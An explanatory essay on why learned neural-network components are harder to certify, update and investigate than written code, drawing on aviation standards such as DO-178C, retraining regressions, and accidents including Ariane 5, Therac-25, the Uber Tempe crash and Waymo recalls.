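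Engineers can instead build a separate detector that compares a picture's internal values in the network with those of the training pictures. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes such a detector for errors made by CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The detector did better than competing methods on the second ImageNet test and on ImageNet-C. But the limits of methods that rely on training data showed on the hard natural photographs of ImageNet-A.

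Every detector of unfamiliar pictures needs a cut-off between familiar and unfamiliar, and *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) describes a perfect cut-off as often unrealistic. Suppose a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar pictures and 5% of familiar ones, and one picture in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Out of 100,000 pictures, 100 are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 familiar pictures, so about 98% of its alarms are false. Raising the cut-off would reduce the false alarms but let more unfamiliar pictures through.

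A model can also be right about unfamiliar inputs. The large model that Li and colleagues tested got 88% of the checkerboard pictures right without special training, so a detector that rejected them all would have thrown away mostly correct answers. By contrast, the check for speeds above 40 m/s never flags a car travelling at 30 m/s.

Conventional code has no advantage when its input is a picture. A hand-written lane-keeping program might look for long, bright, parallel lines, but tyre tracks on a wet road in low sun can look the same. Writing checks in advance for every picture that would confuse the program would be as hard as doing so for a network.

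## Certification and maintenance records: written code has stated reasons, weights do not

The 2 in the braking program has a stated reason, the two-second margin. Developers of critical aviation software must be able to give such reasons for the whole program. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires them to link each requirement to the more detailed requirements below it, and those to lines of code. Engineers call this traceability, and the links must also lead from the code back to the requirements.

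### From a requirement to a line of code

For the braking program, the links might look like this:

| Document | Content |
|---|---|
| System requirement | The car must not hit a stationary obstacle in its lane |
| High-level requirement | Brake if the car would reach the obstacle in under two seconds |
| Low-level requirement | With distance in metres and speed in metres per second, brake if distance is less than 2 × speed |
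| Code | `if distance < 2 * speed:` |

Reading down the table, a reviewer can check that nobody has left out part of a requirement. Reading up, the reviewer can check that nobody has added anything. Suppose the program also contains these lines:

```
if distance == 0:
    distance = last_distance
```

Nothing in the table calls for them, so the reviewer asks the programmer, who explains that the radar reports 0 when a reading fails. The reason is sensible, but if the radar broke down completely, the car would keep using an old distance. For such cases, DO-178C requires developers to write down any requirement that doesn't follow from a higher-level one (a "derived requirement") and send it to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system.

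Traceability proves that a reason exists, but the reason may not be a good one. In the chemical reactor case from the 1980s, perfect links between the documents would not have helped, because the engineers and the programmers interpreted the same requirement differently.

DO-178C is also less strict for software whose failure would do less harm. It has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022, *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*). Level D covers minor failures.

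| What developers have to show | Levels |
|---|---|
| High-level requirements exist and link to the system requirements | A, B, C, D |
| The program meets the high-level requirements in tests, including tests with abnormal inputs | A, B, C, D |
| Low-level requirements exist | A, B, C |
| The program meets the low-level requirements in tests | A, B, C |

### Where the chain breaks for a network

The FAA says that these links "are broken" when the implementation is learned. Nobody derived the weights from the requirements, so nobody can show that the weights cover them. Engineers can still write high-level requirements for a network as they would for any program. They can also trace the code that runs the network to the network's definition, because each multiplication in the code corresponds to one in the definition.

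A single weight may not even have a purpose for anyone to discover. The small braking network computes ReLU(2 × speed − distance) + ReLU(5 − distance). The following network always gives the same output:

ReLU(2 × speed − distance) + 0.1 × ReLU(50 − 10 × distance)

Multiplying a ReLU's input by 10 multiplies its output by 10, and the 0.1 cancels this. Training could produce either version, or one with a different scaling factor. If a reviewer asks why the weight is −10, there is no reason related to braking. In a network this small, the reviewer can still work out what the whole expression does.

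Cofer concludes that the traceability objectives are irrelevant to neural networks because neither the weights nor the lines of code that process them represent design choices.

Aircraft programs often read settings from a separate file, and DO-178C has rules for such files. Dmitriev and colleagues point out that developers who try to get around the problem by treating the weights as this kind of data must verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. They consider this practical for a small set of simple parameters but impossible for a large network.

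SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. The committee's slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), list the gaps in current certification: engineers develop an AI component from data, people can't directly understand its design, and they can't trace that design to the functions the component should perform. None of these gaps concerns randomness, although the committee's page on EUROCAE's website, *WG-114*, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI.

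### How a network can meet the rules at Level D

Dmitriev and colleagues found that the existing rules allow a network at Level D. In their proposal, engineers train the network before software development begins and give it to the programmers as low-level requirements, such as "multiply this input by 0.37 and add the result to the total". The programmers write code that implements these requirements exactly. The high-level requirements are still written in ordinary language, and testers check the finished program against them.

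Since DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements at Level D, nobody has to trace or review the weights. Dmitriev and colleagues went through the Level D objectives of DO-178C and three related standards and concluded that a frozen network could meet all of them. At Level C, developers would have to trace the low-level requirements and show that tests cover them, and Dmitriev and colleagues do not propose a way to do this.

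At Level D, hand-written code may lack stated reasons, just as a network may. Cofer describes software at this level as a "black box", which developers test against its requirements with very little attention to how it works and none to unintended functions.

### The recommended cruise level

The avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace used Level D to get a neural network through the FAA's process. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best altitudes to pilots. Collins replaced the usual algorithm, which needs a lot of computation, with a compact neural network. The function is classified as Level D because pilots decide whether to follow its recommendations.

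Collins didn't need a network to choose a flight level. In 2023, Cofer, who works at the company, listed this task among those for which alternatives already exist and a network only saves memory or computing time. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that Kyle Ford of Collins said in a panel discussion that the purpose was to test the certification process itself. The work with the FAA took more than a year.

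They used an issue paper, a document in which the FAA and a manufacturer settle how to show that something new meets existing rules. Bezzecchi, Cofer and colleagues recount that Collins first submitted a description of the network's architecture, intended use and operational design domain. The company also described the training data, how it had collected and prepared them, and the tools and settings it used in training. Finally, it submitted test results to show that the trained network was accurate and reliable enough for its task.

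The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence would demonstrate compliance, and the approved issue paper records the agreement. It applies to several of the FAA's technical standard orders, which set minimum standards for types of equipment. The network still needed the usual assurance, even though it was only a small part of a larger piece of software.

Collins therefore documented where the weights came from and measured what they did, but gave no reason for any of the weights. Suppose a pilot asks why the function recommends 37,000 feet on a particular flight. An engineer could look up the training data and test results, and run the older algorithm to see whether it gives the same answer. A network that recognises runways in camera images may have no older algorithm for comparison.

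Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude from the case that existing processes can certify novel machine-learning algorithms. Their conclusion is reasonable for Level D, where the rules never required a trace down to the weights. The case does not show whether the same kind of evidence would be enough at Levels A to C, or for a network with a much larger input space. The FAA also tailors issue papers to individual projects, so another manufacturer can't assume the agency will accept the same evidence.

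Ford told the panel that aviation doesn't need to reinvent its methods, because engineers verify a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, however it is implemented. FAA's *Technical Discipline* says instead that assurance for machine learning "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". Ford's description fits Level D well. At the higher levels, traditional assurance also examines the program's internals, and his argument doesn't cover what would replace that examination.

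### The unfinished standard for higher levels

The joint committee's new standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is supposed to fill this gap. It was still unpublished in late October 2026, when EUROCAE listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December, later than the previous target of June 2026. An earlier draft drew about 1,800 comments in an SAE ballot that ended in April 2025, according to SAE International and EUROCAE.

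The first edition will apply only up to Level C, and only to frozen networks trained by supervised learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, could not agree on initial guidance for Levels A and B. EASA has also said it will not initially accept learned components at those levels.

EASA's rules are also at an early stage. The agency published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025 and had not yet responded to the public comments by September 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

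Under EASA's guidance, developers have to trace the finished model back to its data, rather than trace requirements to individual weights. They have to record how they collected and prepared the data and how they trained each version. These records show where the weights came from, but not what each weight is for. They can still help engineers find the cause of a fault, such as a batch of wrongly labelled images.

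The FAA worries that the draft standard focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished network. In meetings with industry, the agency has listed properties that manufacturers should measure, including expected error and how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect the FAA to want requirements for each of these properties and evidence that the installed system meets them.

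Research on Level A has begun. In the FAA-sponsored report *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) invented a system that uses camera images to steer an aircraft to the centre of the runway after touchdown. They organised the safety case around three properties: intent, correctness and innocuity. Innocuity means that any part of the implementation not required for the intended behaviour has no unacceptable effect.

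This would relax the traditional rule. Under DO-178C, the two lines about a distance of 0 need a stated reason. To show innocuity, developers would instead need evidence that anything without a stated reason does no harm. That evidence is hard to get for a large network because nobody can identify which parts the intended behaviour doesn't require. The runway system is hypothetical, and the report isn't FAA policy.

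### Patching code and retraining a network

Stated reasons also help when something goes wrong. Suppose testers find that the car brakes too late because a programmer typed 1.8 instead of 2. Another programmer can find the line, compare it with the requirement and correct the number. The code also shows exactly what the correction changes. The car will now also brake at distances from 1.8 up to 2 times its speed, and will behave as before at all other distances.

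Suppose engineers continue training the neuron that learned to brake below 1.5 × speed + 10, using only examples at 50 m/s, until it brakes correctly at that speed. At 50 m/s, gradient descent changes the weight on speed 50 times as much as the bias, so nearly all of the correction goes into the weight. The new threshold is about 1.8 × speed + 10.

| Speed | Correct threshold | Before retraining | After retraining |
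|---|---|---|---|
| 18 m/s | 36 m | 37 m | 42 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 40 m | 46 m |
| 22 m/s | 44 m | 43 m | 50 m |
| 50 m/s | 100 m | 85 m | 100 m |

The neuron is now correct at 50 m/s but brakes too early at 20 m/s, where it used to be correct. It uses the same weight at all speeds, so a correction for one speed affects the others. The engineers could avoid this by including the old examples in the new training.

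Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google described the general problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) and called it the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If one input to a model begins to behave differently, retraining may change the weights on all the other inputs. Changing the training settings or the selection of data can have the same effect.

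Researchers have since measured the effect by counting negative flips, which are inputs that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose the old model got 900 out of 1,000 test pictures right and the new one gets 920. The new model could have reached that score by correcting 20 of the old model's errors and introducing none, or by correcting 60 and introducing 40.

Pairs of the 100 BERT copies typically disagreed on about 7% of the test questions, or nearly 700. If a company replaced one copy with another that had the same score, up to half of those answers could change from right to wrong, with an equal number changing from wrong to right.

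Updates that improve a model's score also cause negative flips, which are inputs the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Xie, Lai and colleagues found them across the tasks in GLUE, a standard set of language tests, in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021). In *MUSCLE* (2024), Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues used special training to cut the number of negative flips between two generations of Meta's Llama models by up to 40%.

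Updates to commercial models have also caused problems for users. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). The March version was right 84% of the time about whether a number was prime, and the June version was right 51% of the time. GPT-3.5, an older model, improved on the same task over the same period.

In another of their tests, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around the code. A reader would hardly notice the marks, but they would break a program that ran the answers automatically. The model hadn't necessarily become worse at programming, so this is a regression only for users who relied on the old format.

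Repairs to conventional code often go wrong as well. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues examined repairs to four large operating systems, including Linux, and found that between 15% and 24% of the sampled fixes for bugs in released versions were faulty. Programmers who had never worked on the affected files made 27% of the faulty fixes.

Conventional code and neural networks both need retesting after a change. Programmers can often narrow down what to test in code because they can see which other parts use the line they changed. Retraining can alter every weight in a network, so engineers have no similar way to rule out effects in advance. The FAA wants manufacturers to assure the safety of each retrained version, and notes that this limits how often they can update the network.

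The industry hasn't settled how much work an update should require. Years before the cruise-level project, AVSI, an aerospace research cooperative, asked how much retraining a network needs after a change to a sensor or the network's structure. In the discussion Evans reports, Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi company Joby Aviation hoped for periodic updates without full recertification, but said regulators and industry still had to define how this would work.

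Engineers can sometimes change a network's behaviour without retraining it, either by adding a rule around it, as YouTube did, or by editing a few weights directly. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Editing weights is closer to patching code, but its effects are harder to contain. *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) reported that after many such edits, models lost earlier edits and eventually other abilities.

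### Code without an author's reasons

Plenty of conventional code has no stated reasons either. A famous example is a line from the video game Quake III Arena, part of a function that estimates 1/√*x*:

```
i = 0x5f3759df - (i >> 1);
```

The published code does not explain the line, and the only comment on it is a programmer's bewildered swearing. People could still work out what the line does, even though its constant looks as arbitrary as any weight. It treats the bits of a floating-point number *x* as a whole number, which is roughly proportional to the logarithm of *x*. It then halves this whole number and subtracts the result from the constant. Halving a logarithm and changing its sign gives the logarithm of 1/√*x*, and the constant corrects for the way computers store floating-point numbers. In 2003, the mathematician Chris Lomont analysed the method and found a slightly better constant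 by computer search.

Even good documentation can leave out much of what a program's original programmers knew. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), Peter Naur described a group that took over a compiler with its full documentation. When the new group proposed extensions, the original programmers saw that many of them ignored facilities already built into the design and would have spoiled its structure. Naur concluded that programmers' understanding of a program can't be written down completely.

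AI-written code is a harder test, because its reasons may never have been known to any human. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how the AI model Claude, supervised by one engineer, rewrote Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. The Zig version had about 535,000 lines. At 500 lines an hour, a brisk pace for careful review, reading that much code would take about 27 working weeks, so one person can't have read it all in 11 days.

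So nobody can give an author's reason for every line of the Rust version. For many lines, the reason is just that the Zig version did the same thing. Claude can generate an explanation of a particular line if asked, but a reviewer has to check it against the code.

The reviewer can do this because the code is still readable. It has named functions that can be run and tested separately, and a programmer can trace a bug by following the calculation until it goes wrong. To certify such a program at Level C, people could write the missing low-level requirements for each function afterwards and check the code against them. That would be slow and expensive, and they might find no good reason for some of the code. With a large network, they wouldn't know which parts to write requirements for.

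It might seem that a network is readable step by step as well, since each step is only a multiplication or an addition. A program could even print out the image classifier VGG-16 as ordinary source code, with all its weights as constants:

```
total = total + 0.0173 * x[4052]
total = total - 0.0061 * x[4053]
```

Anyone can follow these lines without learning what they contribute to recognising a dog. In the braking program, `distance` and `speed` refer to things outside the computer, so a reader can judge whether a line makes sense. Although the printed network would be written code in form, it would be as hard to review and repair as the original. The practical difference is whether people can divide a component into parts, understand each part and predict the effect of changing it.

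Researchers have worked out how some small networks compute their answers. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues found that a trained network added numbers on a clock with 113 hours by turning them into rotations around a circle and combining the rotations.

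## Accident investigations: what failed in written code and in learned components

After a serious accident, investigators have to find out what a component did and why. Four questions help compare their findings. Does recreating the conditions reproduce the fault? Can investigators trace it to a line of code or a design decision? Did the component violate a written specification? Can engineers check that the repair works?

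### Ariane 5: a number that did not fit

On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 lost its guidance about 30 seconds after lift-off, veered off course and broke up. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a conversion between two number formats.

The rocket carried two identical units that measured its orientation and movement, one active and one in reserve. The program in each unit converted a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit whole number, which can't exceed 32,767. The number depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity and grew too large to convert. The code had no instructions for that case, so the reserve unit shut down, and the active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later. As it failed, the active unit sent out diagnostic data. The main computer processed this as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct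 a deviation that had not happened.

The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where this failure had never occurred. But Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. As a made-up example, a value of 8,000 on Ariane 4 would become 40,000 on Ariane 5 and no longer fit. If the component had been a neural network, engineers would call this distribution shift, because the inputs in use differed from those it was developed for.

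The rocket did not need the result after lift-off, because the calculation was for aligning the units before launch. It continued for about 40 seconds into the flight only because Ariane 4 crews had sometimes needed to restart a countdown quickly, and they had used this feature once, in 1989.

The board could answer most of the four questions with confidence. Engineers ran the software on the ground with data from the flight, and it failed in the same way. Searchers also recovered both units, whose memory contents confirmed the cause.

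The board found both the line of code and the decision behind it. Engineers had identified seven variables that might be too large to convert, and had protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%, because they believed these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. They were wrong about the horizontal velocity value. The source code gave no justification for the decision, and the board concluded that the volume of documents had hidden it from outside reviewers. Yet the board praised the programme's documents as complete and traceable.

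The unit followed its specification, which required it to shut down its processor after any such error. That rule was meant for random hardware faults, but this fault was systematic, so the identical reserve unit was no help. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against that path.

A repair was easy to define and check. The board recommended switching off the alignment program at lift-off and testing the real units with simulated flight data. It also told engineers to list every assumption in the code about the values it received.

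### Therac-25: eight seconds at the keyboard

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by the Canadian company AECL. According to Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, it massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987.

The best-understood accidents happened at a hospital in Tyler, Texas. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how an operator there typed "x" for X-ray treatment in March 1986 when she meant "e" for electron treatment. She moved the cursor back up, corrected the letter and started the beam.

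The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program checked for corrections only at the beginning of that time. The operator typed quickly and finished the correction within the eight seconds. One part of the program then positioned the equipment for electrons, while another still used the settings for X-rays. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months later. Another patient died after the same sequence of events occurred in April.

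This was a race condition, a kind of fault that *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) uses as an example of a systematic failure. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day after the March accident but couldn't reproduce the fault or find anything wrong. After the April accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, retraced the operator's steps with her, and with practice he could trigger the error whenever he wanted. An AECL engineer who tried it failed until Hager explained how fast to type. The engineers had repeated the test without matching the timing of the keystrokes, which was part of the input.

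In January 1987, a different bug caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington. In simplified form, the faulty code worked like this:

```
counter = counter + 1
if counter != 0:
    check_turntable()
```

The counter was stored in one byte, which can hold numbers only up to 255. On every 256th pass it returned to 0, and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed the "set" button at one of those moments, while the turntable was in the wrong position. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

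This time, investigators could not reproduce the fault by running the machine. Leveson and Turner report that AECL spent a week checking the hardware, then read the code and found a flaw that could explain the accident. But nobody has been able to determine which software errors, if any, caused the other three accidents.

The program was also hard to compare with a specification. A reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noted an apparent lack of documentation on software specifications, and AECL admitted that it had no single test plan for the software.

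AECL fixed the Yakima bug by setting the variable to a fixed nonzero number instead of adding 1 to it. Checking the whole machine was much harder. When an FDA reviewer examined AECL's test data for the Tyler repair, the data seemed to prove that the repair did not work. AECL then said a technician had filled in the form incorrectly. An FDA official wrote that even if the latest repair was correct, other software faults might still cause serious injuries.

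The FDA therefore required hardware that could stop the beam independently of the software. The older Therac-20 had the same editing bug, but its protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. At the University of Chicago, the bug only blew fuses whenever new students practised on the machine.

### Tempe: a pedestrian with changing labels

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists how the car's software classified her and where it predicted she would go:

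| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
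| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software detected her in good time but never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB describes what the classifier did but not how Uber built it. Systems that classify objects from sensor data typically use a learned component, and the NTSB mentions that developing such systems relies on machine learning. It is therefore reasonable to infer that the wrong labels came from a learned component.

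### What the written rules did with the labels

The wrong labels alone did not determine what the car would do. The system also followed several rules that the NTSB describes as part of its design. One of them discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. In code, such a rule might look like this (the actual code is not public):

```
if new_label != old_label:
    positions = [latest_position]
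```

As a hypothetical example, if a person is 12 m to the left of the car's path and one second later is 10.5 m away, the person is approaching the path at 1.5 m/s and will reach it in seven seconds. A program can't calculate that speed from the latest position alone. In Tempe, every new label left the system with only one position, so it had to start the calculation again.

Other rules assigned each object a likely goal. The system generally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would continue along it, and that an object labelled "other" would stay still. The design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The system could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only from the person's movement, and only while the label stayed "pedestrian".

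The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second because Uber was worried about false alarms. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Hard braking no longer could, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

A rough calculation indicates how much the braking rules may have affected the impact speed. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at about 19.3 m/s and was about 22 m from the point of impact. At the system's braking limit of 7 m/s², it needed 19.3² / (2 × 7), or about 27 m, to stop. The car would still have hit her, but at under 20 mph if the brakes had reached that strength immediately. Brakes take time to build up force, however, and the system also limited how quickly they could do so.

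### Four answers for two kinds of component

Investigators could reconstruct the crash in detail from the Tempe data. Uber played back the recorded sensor information for them, but the *Vehicle Automation Report* does not mention anyone rerunning the original software to see whether the classifier would produce the same labels.

The NTSB identified particular rules that kept the car from stopping in time, and Uber explained why it had suppressed braking. Nobody gave a comparable reason why the system applied the label "vehicle" 4.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB says only that identifying objects is challenging for any automated driving system.

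The rules worked as their designers intended, so the fault was in the design. The correct label was obvious to a person, but as with other perception tasks, no written condition specified exactly which sensor data should count as a pedestrian.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions after its label changed. A programmer can test this rule on its own by supplying any sequence of labels and positions. To check the whole system, Uber ran a September 2018 version on the sensor data from the crash. Uber reported that the new version classified the woman correctly 88 m away and would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

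The test is good evidence that the new version could handle this scene. But the version included many changes, so the result doesn't show which of them caused the improvement. Correctly classifying one woman with a bicycle also doesn't show that the classifier would recognise others in different light or from a different angle.

The table sets these findings beside those from the conventional cases:

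| Case | Fault recurred | Cause located | Violated a written specification | Check of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | Yes, in simulation | Unprotected conversion | No, it shut down as specified | Possible with simulated flight data |
| Therac-25, Tyler | Yes, with fast typing | Missed correction | Software specification apparently missing | Tests, plus independent hardware |
| Therac-25, Yakima, 1987 | Not during the investigation | Counter returning to 0 | Software specification apparently missing | Tests, plus independent hardware |
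| Tempe, classifier | No rerun reported | Wrong labels, but no reason for them | No exact specification for the task | Replay of one scene |
| Tempe, written rules | No rerun reported | Design decisions | No, they followed the design | Replay, and separate tests of each rule |

The clearest difference is that investigators traced failures in written code to an instruction or a decision that somebody could examine and change, but traced the classifier's failure only as far as a list of wrong outputs. This supports the argument that weights lack readable design intent, although the evidence about the classifier comes from a single crash and assumes that the classifier was learned.

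The other columns don't clearly separate conventional code from learned components. The hardest fault to reproduce and the failure most clearly caused by a change in conditions were both in conventional code. Missing or inadequate specifications contributed to the Ariane and Therac accidents and the Tempe crash.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified, because the danger comes from how parts and people interact. It concludes that AI systems are less novel and easier to assess than many people assume. The Tempe crash supports much of this argument. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because its radar could interfere with Uber's, and the human operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time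 to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

Better supervision could have prevented the death even if nobody understood the classifier's weights. Similarly, the Therac-20's circuits prevented overdoses while the bug was still undiscovered.

### Recent recalls of driverless cars

Two recent recalls by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, show how little the public may learn about the component that failed. In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall because its cars could illegally pass stopped school buses. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the cars could do this after first slowing or stopping.

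That description fits at least two explanations. A learned component may have stopped detecting the bus's flashing lights or extended stop arm, or a written rule may have allowed the car to move again too soon. The public record is not enough to determine which happened. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is still investigating the causes of the later incidents.

It is also unclear whether the repair worked. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), Waymo told NHTSA that it had updated all affected cars by 17 November 2025, before it formally filed the recall. NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after that date. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate, but has not concluded that the repair failed.

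The word "most" means little without the amount of driving before and after the update. If 10 incidents had occurred in the two months before it and 15 in the ten months after, 60% would have come after the update, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 5 to 1.5. The total number of incidents is hidden from the public, so outsiders can't do this calculation with the real figures.

In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars after some drove into closed construction zones on freeways. ABC7's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) attributes this to self-driving software that could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures. The fault may have been in perception, as the word "recognise" suggests, or elsewhere in the system if the word was used loosely. The cars would also have entered the zones if a network had detected the signs correctly and the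 route-planning code had ignored them.

Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports that Waymo's cars had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times by late November. Waymo had no final repair and was keeping its cars off freeways. Ordinary code can enforce this narrower operational design domain with a map of the roads, preventing further entries even before engineers correct the underlying fault.

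### Missing records and uneventful journeys

A handful of famous accidents can't show how often each kind of software fails. People study these cases because the consequences were severe and somebody published the details. Companies often control which details become public. Leveson notes that the Therac-25 accidents were never officially investigated, so only partial information about the software's development is available. In the Tempe case, Uber supplied the data and ran the simulation of its own repair.

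Accident reports also rarely include the number of times nothing went wrong. The hospital in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients with the Therac-25 before its first serious accident, but nobody recorded how many times an operator had corrected the treatment type within eight seconds. Without that number, investigators can't estimate how often the bug caused harm when the conditions for it arose.

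Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and their operators occasionally met pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The NTSB also lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in automated mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. These figures don't show how many pedestrians had crossed in front of the cars at night, how often the classifier had mislabelled them, or how often an operator had braked in time.
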